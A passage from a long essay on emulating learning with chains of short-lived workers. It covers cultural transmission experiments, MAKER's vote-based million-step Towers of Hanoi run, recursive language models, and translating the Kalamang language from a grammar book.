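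A follow-up experiment found that complex strategies spread mainly through demonstrations, although written descriptions also helped. A tree can store a demonstration as a list of comparisons and their results. But to learn gnome sort from that list, a worker would have to work out why the demonstrator went back to B and C after the swap. Copying the same six comparisons wouldn't sort most other starting orders.

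Selection can partly replace credit assignment. Nobody has to explain why gnome sort is better if people can see who scores well and imitate them. Derex and colleagues, in their review of the field, report experiments in which solutions improved over generations even though people didn't understand why they worked. Selecting this way carries the danger Christiano saw in any search that keeps whatever scores well.

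A better solution can also disappear because people don't copy it. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes chains in which people looked for the most profitable route through a network and could learn from earlier solutions. Levin Brinkmann, who led the work, told the blog of Empirica, the software used to run the experiment, that 177 people took part. In some chains, an algorithm took one person's place. Results improved after the algorithm's turn, but the improvement didn't last. People seem to have copied the algorithm less often than they copied other people whose solutions were about as good.

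Having more teachers can make up for the weakness of any one of them. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reviews an experiment on complex tasks such as tying knots. Each new person could watch one predecessor in some chains and five in others, and the chains with five teachers made much more progress.

### Memory without notes

A group can also keep a habit going without any written record, as long as new members overlap with old ones. In *Crowd Memory*, Lasecki, White and colleagues (2012) had online workers jointly control a character in the video game *Half-Life 2* for an hour. The character repeatedly circled through the same rooms. Each room had two buttons, and either one opened the next door, but the researchers had told the first workers to press a particular one. Later workers could learn which one only by watching the crowd.

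The crowd pressed the right button more than 95% of the time, even though its membership changed completely several times. Near the end, the supply of new workers ran low, and for a moment nobody was connected. The next workers pressed the wrong button. A written note of the right button would have survived the gap.

The crowd remembered only one bit of information, a choice between two buttons. The test was also lenient, because the right button was defined as whichever one the crowd had pressed last. A crowd that changed buttons once and then kept pressing the new one would have made only one mistake.

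Lasecki and colleagues got a clearer result about individual memory. They had workers find gold three times, always behind the same one of nine doors. On average, workers opened about 12 doors in their first session. Those who came back later the same day opened 4.7, when the minimum was three. Many online workers evidently remember a small job for hours, so a system that assumes they have no memory may be benefiting from what they remember. Experiments on short-lived workers have to prevent this, as Lasecki and colleagues did in the maze by admitting only people who hadn't taken part before.

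### A language that gets easier

People learn languages mostly from examples, and a chain of learners can change a language without meaning to. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) invented "alien" words for 27 pictures, each showing one of three shapes in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. The first learner in each chain studied about half of the words and then tried to name all 27 pictures. The next learner studied those answers. Nobody in the four chains of ten people knew that their words came from another participant.

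The original words were random, so the first learners couldn't know what to call a picture they hadn't studied. By the tenth generation, the languages had only two to five words left. In one of them, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally and *poi* meant anything that spiralled, while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. Some of the last learners reproduced their language perfectly, including the names of pictures they hadn't studied. But the *tuge* language no longer had different words for a red object and a blue one.

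In a second experiment with four more chains, Kirby and colleagues stopped the languages from getting easier in this way. If one word stood for several pictures, the next learner studied it with only one of them. These languages kept many more words:

| Generation | Different words, first experiment | Different words, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 | 27 |
| 1 | 17–24 | 11–26 |
| 5 | 4–11 | 16–21 |
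| 10 | 2–5 | 12–23 |

The languages still became easier to learn, because their words developed parts. In one chain, the first part of a word came to stand for colour, the second for shape and the third for movement, with one exception. Nine parts are enough to make 27 words, and someone who studies half of the words will almost certainly see all nine. Nobody planned this; each learner tried to reproduce the language, and whatever they could work out from incomplete examples was more likely to survive.

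A tree that learned French from its own earlier translations could go wrong in the same way. The two French past tenses that can translate "couldn't" are hard to tell apart, so one of them might disappear. After that, each worker's translations would agree with those of the worker before, but they would often be wrong. Agreement along a chain shows only that the material is easy to pass on. To keep both tenses, the workers would have to go back to real French texts or speakers.

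Having less time to learn makes the loss worse. Berdicevskis and Semenuks (2022), in *Imperfect language learning reduces morphological overspecification*, ran 45 chains of ten people with an invented language of 16 sentences. The verb endings repeated information that the nouns already gave. Most learners in the normal chains saw the whole language six times, which took about six and a half minutes in total. In the other chains, some learners had only half as long, and these chains lost more of the redundant endings. The loss was gradual and never complete, and it was about as large in chains with three learners who had less time as in chains with nine.

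More recent work has reproduced the general effect with meaningless material. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, people repeated sequences of flashing coloured lights from memory, and their versions then went to the next person. Wolters, Kirby and Arnon (2025), in *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning*, ran a similar experiment in a web browser with fewer sequences. The sequences again came to contain recurring chunks, a few very common and most rare, like the words of a real language.

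### Learning during a turn

The participants in all these experiments could learn during their turn and already had a lifetime of learning behind them. Six sentences were enough for the video game players because they already knew what keys and doors are for. Thompson's participants improved with practice even when they worked alone. Kirby's learners had used a language for years and could pick up a pattern in the new words without anyone explaining what a word ending was.

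Workers in meta-execution start from the same point every time and may see only a few words. They could still discover the patterns in Kirby's second experiment, but only explicitly. In one of those languages, words for blue objects began with *l* and words for spiralling objects ended in *-pilu*. A worker could receive two words, notice that both end in *-pilu*, and ask what their pictures have in common. Other workers would compare the colours, shapes and movements, and report that both objects spiral. Another would write this as a rule, and more workers would test it on the remaining words.

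A tree with 14 words to study could compare them in 91 pairs, with several calls for each pair. That is a manageable amount of work, but someone would first have to write an instruction to compare word endings with picture features. Kirby's learners needed no such instruction, and many didn't realise that the test included pictures they hadn't studied.

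## Running a million steps with language models

Comparing 14 invented words in pairs takes a few hundred calls. Learning a real language by explicit steps would take vastly more, and one wrong result near the start could spoil everything that later workers build on it. Suppose that a worker gets each step right with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. The chance that all s steps succeed is then pˢ. At 99.9% accuracy, a run of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability

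0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and a run of a million steps practically never does. For a 90% chance of finishing a million steps, a worker could make only about one error in ten million.

Real runs don't always fail this smoothly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of mistakes, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly related to how full the model's context was, so a larger context wouldn't necessarily prevent them.

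### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that completed a million-step run of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes to the third of three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for 20. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

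MAKER makes a separate call for every move. Each call supplies the positions of the disks, the previous move and a fixed strategy:

- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model replies with the next move and the new positions, which the software copies into the next call. With two disks, the smaller one goes to the middle peg, the larger one goes to the third peg, and the smaller one joins it there.

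This is Ought's chain of workers, except that the note passed from one to the next stays the same size. However long the run has lasted, the next worker needs only the positions of 20 disks and the last move, and so avoids the catching up that took up the programmers' time in Ought's relay.

### Voting on each move

Repeating a step this small takes little work. MAKER collects answers to the same step until one answer has k more votes than any other. To see how much this helps, suppose each vote is right with probability p and, unfavourably, all the wrong votes go to a single wrong answer.

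Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it has n wrong votes, it has n + k right ones, so its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The wrong answer ends k votes ahead, and the probability is pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original, whatever n is. The total chance of a wrong result is therefore ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times the total chance of a right one. The two chances add up to 1, which gives

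P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For a worker who is right 99% of the time, the Hanoi run looks like this:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong result per step | Wrong steps expected in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% | 3.1 |
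| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more calls and cuts the chance of any error in the whole run from 66% to about 1%. Each further vote allows a run 99 times as long at about the same risk. A lead of only 11 votes would keep the chance of any error below 0.1% even over the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations needed to train the French translation network. The obstacle to such a run is the amount of work, which voting would multiply by 11.

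Letting each call make several moves would reduce the number of calls but make voting much less efficient, because two answers agree only if all their moves match. If a worker gets 99% of moves right and the target is a 95% chance of completing the whole run correctly, Meyerson and colleagues' formula gives roughly twice the cost with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 17,000 times the cost with 1,000.

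### The run itself

Before counting votes, MAKER discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these can be signs of faulty reasoning. In one type of discarded answer, the model treated disk 2 as free to move, although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the strategy implied there would be only one, raised the possibility that it had misunderstood the stacks, and kept repeating its reasoning until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens.

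Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it helped more on steps where the model tended to repeat the same mistake. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, and it fell when the software rejected both.

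To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured each candidate's accuracy on a sample of moves. Small models without extended reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones. The team picked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, which they expected to be thousands of dollars cheaper than the other proprietary models they tested. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

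With about one error in 1,000 answers, a lead of three votes was enough. The run took more than three million calls and, based on the length of the shortest answers, at least 800 million tokens of output. All 1,048,575 moves were correct.

Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. The list of disks on the third peg began with disk 14, at the bottom, and ended with disk 2, at the top. In some answers, the model read the list from the wrong end and moved a disk onto disk 14. Extra samples confirmed that the right answer's lead would keep growing, but the run would have failed if the model had been slightly more likely to misread the list.

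### When most workers make the same mistake

Voting lowers accuracy if the most common answer is wrong. When each vote has a 0.4 chance of being right and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer wins only 23% of the time if winning requires a lead of three votes, and about 2% of the time if it requires a lead of ten.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, a row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping along a strip with one empty cell. With 11 pieces on each side, OpenAI's o4-mini, making one move per call and accepting a move once it led the vote by three, solved the puzzle in 76% of runs. With 12 it solved 16%, and with 13 it never succeeded, although that version takes only 195 moves.

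The model made almost no errors on most moves, but was wrong more than half the time on a few. On those, it generally knew which piece to move but left out a red piece when it wrote the new position, which contained a long row of identical letters. GPT-5.2 had a similar problem with an extra blue piece. In Hanoi every disk has its own number, which makes such slips less likely. MAKER also checked that every answer listed all 20 disks exactly once. Counting the pieces would have caught the missing one, but grammar rules have no fixed total for a worker to check.

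Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to have the workers look ahead when they disagree, which can expose an error that isn't visible in a single step. The system accepts a move if several independent answers agree. If they don't, it asks the model to write out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, then takes a vote on the disputed move as it appears in these sequences. With 13 pieces on each side, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%, while the average solution grew from 1.5 million tokens to 7 million. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from zero to 100% with 15 pieces.

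Splitting a task as finely as possible is therefore not always best, even when the rules are known. Different models also struggled with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might avoid some shared mistakes. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes MAKER's voting, which relies on repeated random samples, from checks in which one result logically determines another.

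### Models that call themselves

A Hanoi position fits easily into one call, but a learner's examples and notes may not. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets a model work on an input that it never reads in full. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model the input's length and opening text. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, divide it up and call a model on each part. The code stores the results in more variables, and the main model sees only the beginning of anything the code prints.

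These variables work much like pointers in meta-execution. One line of code can send a thousand chapters to helpers without the main model reading any of them. But the main model also keeps a record of the code it has written, so it can change its plan when a first attempt fails. In meta-execution, a new worker would make each of those decisions.

Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of task. CodeQA asks questions about software projects. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers draw on a few of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries. GPT-5 was the main model, and the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls it sent out. At depth 0 the main model can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater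 depths the helpers can call helpers of their own. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question:

| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0 (input too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
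| Depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 65.5 ($0.33) |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

When the task was to find a few relevant documents, most of the benefit came from keeping the text outside the model. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94 on BrowseComp-Plus when it could read the documents from a file. Helpers mattered more when the answer depended on nearly everything in the input, as in OOLONG-Pairs. Tasks of this kind are closer to learning, because a rule of grammar has to fit many sentences. However, OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, and costs varied widely between them.

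Greater depth didn't help every model. With Qwen3-Coder in both roles, the OOLONG score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. That model often wrote faulty code, and letting its helpers write code too gave it more chances to fail.

### Deeper recursion in theory and practice

In theory, these systems get their power from depth. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursive models with a fixed number of levels can do no more than a single model that summarises its own work. If the number of levels can grow with the problem, recursive models can reach the class EXP, as Hubinger had shown for weak HCH. The proofs don't account for errors that accumulate from level to level.

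An extra level often made results worse. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with two open models and 20 questions per test. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0% alone, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. Its improvement from zero is misleading because DeepSeek alone had often found the answer but lost the point for writing it in the wrong format.

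Wang also asked the models to find a number hidden in a long text. On its own, DeepSeek was always right and took 3.6 seconds on average. At depth 2, it was right 70% of the time and took 344.5 seconds. In one failure, it was asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text but listed those of nuclear physics, which it knew from training. A tree meant to learn from a book could also answer from training instead, and this could go unnoticed if the answers were correct.

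Apple reports that recursion often lowers scores when the input fits in the model's context, and that it helps less with tasks that depend heavily on meaning. In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), the system tries several programs and chooses among them using the agreement between their answers, the length of the reasoning and the model's stated confidence. These signals resemble MAKER's votes and length limit, and they too could fail when a model is consistently and confidently wrong.

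Performance also depends on how well a model divides a task. On LongCoT-mini, a test of linked problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its mathematics score fell from 26% to 5.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to split the problems, the mathematics score rose to 32% and the overall score to 65.6%.

Training can supply some of this ability. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights on 1,000 successful runs by a larger model. This raised its scores on the four long-input tasks by a median of 28%. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to delegate and what to tell its helpers. They found that models trained this way could solve much harder tasks than those they were trained on.

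Delegation raises the credit assignment problem again, because a model that invents its own subtasks has no correct answers to check its results against. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, train one model to divide a task, solve the pieces and write criteria for judging the results. This improved average scores by about 5 and 13 points on two sets of text-based tasks, and learning to judge also made the model better at solving. All this learning happened in the weights, so the training produced better workers but did not show workers learning by explicit steps. Delegation methods are already widely used. According to *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex now call helpers from within code.

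### Model calls that carry out the training

A few systems come closer to emulated learning. *Verbalized Machine Learning* (2024) updates a written description instead of weights. One model call uses the description to make predictions. Another takes the description, the predictions and the right answers, and writes a new description.

One example task is to sort points on a plane into two classes. The current rule assigns a point to class 1 if its first coordinate is above 0.3 or its second is above 0, and to class 0 otherwise. It gets six of ten points right, and the next call has to improve it. This is the loop from meta-execution, with the description as the state. *FlowBot* (2026) uses a similar division of labour for tasks with several steps. Like TextGrad, it asks a model to trace an error back from the final output, as in backpropagation.

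*GradReason* (2026) uses a language model to decide which updates to try when training an ordinary neural network, while software does all the arithmetic. The language model examines the last ten saved sets of weights, the recent gradients and the network's test scores, then writes code for an update that replaces one pass through the training data. If the update fails an acceptance test, the system restores the earlier weights and goes back to normal training.

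A transformer can also run a training algorithm within a single call. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a design for a transformer that performs gradient descent inside its network as it reads a series of examples. But what it learns is lost when the call ends unless the transformer writes it down.

None of these systems uses a separate model call for each arithmetic step of gradient descent. MAKER suggests that small models could do these steps reliably, because each would have a known rule and one right answer, as in Hanoi. Some errors would also do less harm in learning than in Hanoi. If a worker in the perceptron's first update had written 2 instead of 1 for the first weight, the second example would have changed the weights to (2, −1, 0), which still give the right French tense for both sentences. But losing the pointer to the list of weights would erase everything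 the perceptron had learned.

Perfect execution doesn't protect a learner from bad data. After two examples, the perceptron's weights were (1, −1, 0). Suppose another sentence contains a phrase like "at a time", but its translator mistakenly used the tense for single occasions. Its inputs are (1, 0, 1) and its label is negative. The perceptron gives it a score of 1, which counts as an error, so it subtracts the inputs and its weights become (0, −1, −1). It will now choose the wrong tense for Dai's sentence about the undisciplined children. All 19 calls were correct, so taking more votes on each one would not have prevented this mistake.

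A better learner would consider whether the sentence is an exception or the translator made a mistake. Workers could vote on that too, but repeated votes by one model show only which explanation it tends to choose. To find out which explanation is right, they would have to compare the sentence with others, and someone would have to decide which ones to compare and how many exceptions justify changing a rule.

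Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to devise one, and they gave MAKER its plan. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from the company where most of them work, identifies idea generation and planning as the next tasks to divide. In a small experiment, they let agents choose how to split multiplication problems and vote on the proposed splits. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones. But each multiplication problem has a single right answer, and methods for splitting it are well known.

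Learning also has no fixed number of steps. MAKER could set its lead at three votes because the length of the run was known from the start. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that in open-ended work, repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A tree that adopted a wrong grammar rule could apply it correctly for thousands of steps before any worker had reason to doubt it.

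## Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

A tree that starts from a published grammar has to use the rules of a language but doesn't have to discover them. Researchers have given language models this easier task with Kalamang, a Papuan language of eastern Indonesia with around 130 speakers. Almost nothing in Kalamang is online, so models can't have learned it in training the way they learned French.

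In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues created a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. One of those colleagues was Eline Visser, the linguist who wrote the Kalamang grammar. A model receives reference materials in its prompt and translates a sentence to or from Kalamang. Its weights don't change, so each call is like a short-lived worker who studies a book, translates one sentence and forgets both.

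*Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as Visser's grammar, a word list and 375 sentences in both languages. Tanzer and colleagues also prepared two shorter versions of the grammar. One is about 50,000 tokens long and has an overview chapter, the word list and a table of morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. The other is about 100,000 tokens long and has the chapters they thought most important for translation.

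The benchmark uses chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its short runs of characters with those in a correct translation. A word with the right stem but the wrong ending therefore earns partial credit. But "he is not sick" also scores well when the correct translation is "he is sick".

The models of late 2024 and early 2025 improved enormously when they had the book. These are their chrF scores for translating into Kalamang, as MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, and Meta's *Llama 4* page reported them:

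| Model | No materials | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 42.2 | 39.7 |

The second half of the book added two to four points for Claude and the two Gemini models. It made no difference to MiniMax's model and lowered the scores of the other three, so reading more of the book doesn't always help, even when it all fits in the context.

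A person who had learned from the same book also took the original test. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) argues that the comparison with the model is somewhat flawed, because the person could keep learning from the test sentences while translating them, whereas the model started afresh each time. The paper also points out that the test has only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that Visser wrote her book to describe the language to linguists rather than to teach it.

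The test sentences have been on a public dictionary website since 2020, so a model might have seen them in training. If it had memorised them, though, it would do well without the book, and newer models still don't. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, tested GPT-5.2 on 500 other Kalamang sentences without any materials. It scored 12.0 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also takes word order into account. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) ruled out memorised grammar by scanning a previously undigitised 373-page grammar of Kanuri, an African language.

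### Explanations or examples

Visser's grammar contains both explanations of rules and more than 1,000 translated example sentences. Aycock and colleagues separated the two to find out which of them the models were using. They gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash and combined the benchmark's two sets of test sentences into one set of 100. The scores here are chrF++, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table:

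| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Up to five similar sentences for each word | 850 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Example sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
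| Whole book, word list and the same 400 sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating Kalamang into English. For translating into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples, but Aycock and colleagues closed most of that gap by laying out the examples more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence, which scored 33.7. The book's explanations alone did worse than a plain word list, although they were nine times as long.

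The team then checked whether vocabulary could account for the scores. For each of 17 prompts, they measured the share of distinct words in the correct translations that appeared in the prompt. This share accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English. The whole book contains slightly more of the necessary Kalamang words than the examples do, which is enough to explain its small advantage. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models could use grammatical explanations effectively for translation.

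Vocabulary can't fully explain the scores, however. The prompt with a few similar sentences for each word drew on the same collection as a longer prompt that included every sentence, and across the test both covered 46.3% of the Kalamang vocabulary. Yet the short prompt scored 38.9 on translation into Kalamang, while the long one scored 26.6. Selecting sentences raised the score by about 12 points, more than the explanations did in total.

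Aycock and colleagues found much the same with Nepali and Guarani, which the models already knew a little. With Guarani, the whole book made translation worse. Gemini scored 26.6 into Guarani without any materials, 25.8 with the book's examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations alone.

Grammatical information helped more when the task was about grammar. In one test, Gemini had to label the parts of Kalamang words, for example as "fish" plus an object marker. It labelled 40.1% correctly with the whole book and 45.4% with the examples alone. Adding a list of the language's general features, such as whether it has articles, to the examples raised the score to 46.1%. This very small gain came from short standardised statements instead of the book's prose.

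### Later evidence on grammar rules

*Back to School* (2024) added materials one at a time. The score for translating Kalamang into English was 4.4 with a word list and sentences, and adding the grammar book raised it to 13.9. For translating English into Kalamang, adding the book lowered the score from 13.2 to 12.2. A grammar book also contains example sentences, so the large gain doesn't show that its explanations helped.

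Grammar rules may help more when someone rewrites them as code. Ravikumar and colleagues cite work by Chen Zhang's group, who did this by hand and found that it improved translation. Ravikumar's system automates the conversion. A language model reads each section of a grammar and extracts rules in a fixed format, which records the part of speech, the kind of ending, its meaning and the conditions under which it applies. The system then removes duplicates and turns the remaining rules into short procedures. It obtained 399 rules from Visser's book.

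With these rules in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 25.3 translating Kalamang into English, compared with 11.3 without any materials and 27.8 with full sections of the book, so the rules kept most of the book's benefit. But the descriptions that came with the rules may also have supplied some vocabulary, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects the way Aycock and colleagues had. The extracted rules slightly lowered the score on Mandan, a Native American language with very complex words.

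*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) tested grammar passages in another way. The prompts contained two dictionary entries for each word, a few similar sentences and two passages from a grammar. The researchers trained small models on other languages to use such prompts well, then tested them on Kalamang. Models trained and tested without the grammar passages lost only 1.5 points when translating into Kalamang and 0.2 when translating into English. Without the dictionary, the losses were 8.4 and 7.0, and without the sentences, they were 7.3 and 9.1.

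The system searched for grammar passages that shared sequences with the sentence. This works well for finding similar examples but poorly for finding the relevant rule, because a passage about object markers may not contain any word from the sentence it would help translate. Grammar may therefore have seemed useless partly because workers were sent the wrong pages.

### One sentence, step by step

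Visser's book gives the sentence *Ma sontum lengetat merengguen*, "He gathered the village people", as an example of how Kalamang words combine several endings. A tree could translate it in these steps:

| Step | Entry or rule the worker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up *ma* | Dictionary entry | He or she |
| Look up *sontum* | Dictionary entry | Person |
| Look up *merengguen* | Dictionary entry | Gather |
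| Remove *-at* from *lengetat* | *-at* marks the object of the verb | *lenget*, as object |
| Remove *-et* from *lenget* | *-et* can form a noun for a person | *leng*, with a noun ending |
| Look up *leng* | Dictionary entry | Village, so *lenget* is a villager |
| Find the whole object | The marker goes on the last word of the object | *sontum lenget*, village people |
| Put the parts together | The word left over, *ma*, is the subject | He or she gathers the village people |

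The worker that splits *lengetat* has to know that endings like *-at* always come after endings like *-et*, so it should remove the last ending first. Every other step needs one entry or one rule, and only the last step needs the whole sentence.

The result still differs slightly from Visser's translation. Kalamang uses *ma* for both "he" and "she", and no ending in this sentence marks the action as past, so a translator has to work out the pronoun and tense from the surrounding text. In another sentence, Gemini, given the whole book, wrote "He/She", as a grammar book might, instead of choosing one.

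The ending *-et* causes more trouble. In *Ma reitkon purapi anat kamatet*, "He sent me one hundred and fifty thousand rupiah", it follows the verb *kamat*, "send". Here it is a verb ending that Visser labels irrealis, a category that languages often use for events that haven't happened. The noun ending *-et* can follow verbs too, as in *amkeiret*, "birth parent", from *amkeit*, "give birth", where the verb's *t* becomes an *r*. A worker who knows only that *-et* follows a verb can't tell which ending it is. The worker can tell from the rest of the sentence, because *kamatet* comes at the end, where the verb belongs, and *amkeiret* in Visser's example carries a further ending that goes on nouns. This is the same difficulty as with "couldn't" in French, but here a worker could follow a written rule about what to check.

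Some recent systems for other rare languages carry out such steps separately. *WARDEN* (2026) transcribes and translates Wardaman, an Aboriginal language of Australia, using six hours of training data. Many transcribed words don't match the dictionary exactly because of transcription errors and unfamiliar endings. For each word, ordinary software finds the most similarly spelled of about 2,300 entries, then looks for known prefixes and suffixes. A language model then receives the candidates.

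### Building a sentence from its parts

Once the words have meanings, the tree has to combine them. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a method much like the one Christiano sketched for Dai. They worked with Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers in northwest China, and Chintang, which has about 5,000 in Nepal.

Their method uses a diagram that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Software goes through the diagram from the bottom up. At each step it takes a word and the words or phrases that depend on it, describes their grammar, inserts any relevant rules and leaves a blank for the meaning of the combined phrase. The language model fills in the blanks in order, ending with the meaning of the whole sentence. A sentence of 20 words takes at most 19 steps. Christiano's workers had no such diagram, so they had to try every way of splitting each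 phrase.

Pei and colleagues compared this with two simpler prompts. One contained only dictionary entries, and the other added the same grammar rules as a plain list. Another language model scored each translation from 0 to 100 for how well it preserved the meaning. The best model in the experiment, Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, did as follows:

| Material in the prompt | Xibe | Chintang |
|---|---|---|
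| Dictionary entries | 55.7 | 37.5 |
| Dictionary entries and a list of rules | 59.7 | 43.2 |
| Dictionary entries and rules arranged in steps | 63.3 | 65.1 |

For Chintang, giving the rules as a list raised the score by about six points, and giving them as steps raised it by almost 28. Smaller models sometimes did worse with the list than with only a dictionary. On Xibe, a version of Qwen3 with four billion weights scored 44.5 with only a dictionary, 28.6 with the list, and only 41.8 with the steps.

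This is more encouraging for explicit rules than Aycock and colleagues' results, which came from models that had to find the right rule in a long book and work out where to use it. But the steps included a lot of help, because people who knew the languages had already drawn the diagrams for the test sentences and labelled every word's grammar. The prompt with a list of rules used these diagrams only to select the rules.

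Pei and colleagues next tried to train models to produce the steps themselves. Qwen3 with eight billion weights scored 24.4 on Chintang with the list of rules and 45.6 when given the steps. After training on completed examples, it scored 26.4 when writing its own steps, and 25.6 after further reinforcement learning. The models quickly learned the format but linked the wrong words and chose the wrong meanings. Pei and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle may be that the models don't know enough to analyse these languages. They also say their reinforcement learning was small in scale and didn't reward correct diagrams.

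Mistakes in intermediate phrases often carried through to the final translation. Gemma's final translations of Chintang sentences scored 72.8 on average when it got every intermediate phrase right and 51.7 when it got at least one wrong. Difficult sentences probably account for part of this difference, since they would produce more errors at every stage.

The model in these experiments received the whole sentence and wrote all the steps in one reply. A tree could instead give each blank to a new worker and collect votes on the answer, as MAKER did, but voting wouldn't correct workers who consistently link the wrong words.

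### How much each worker has to see

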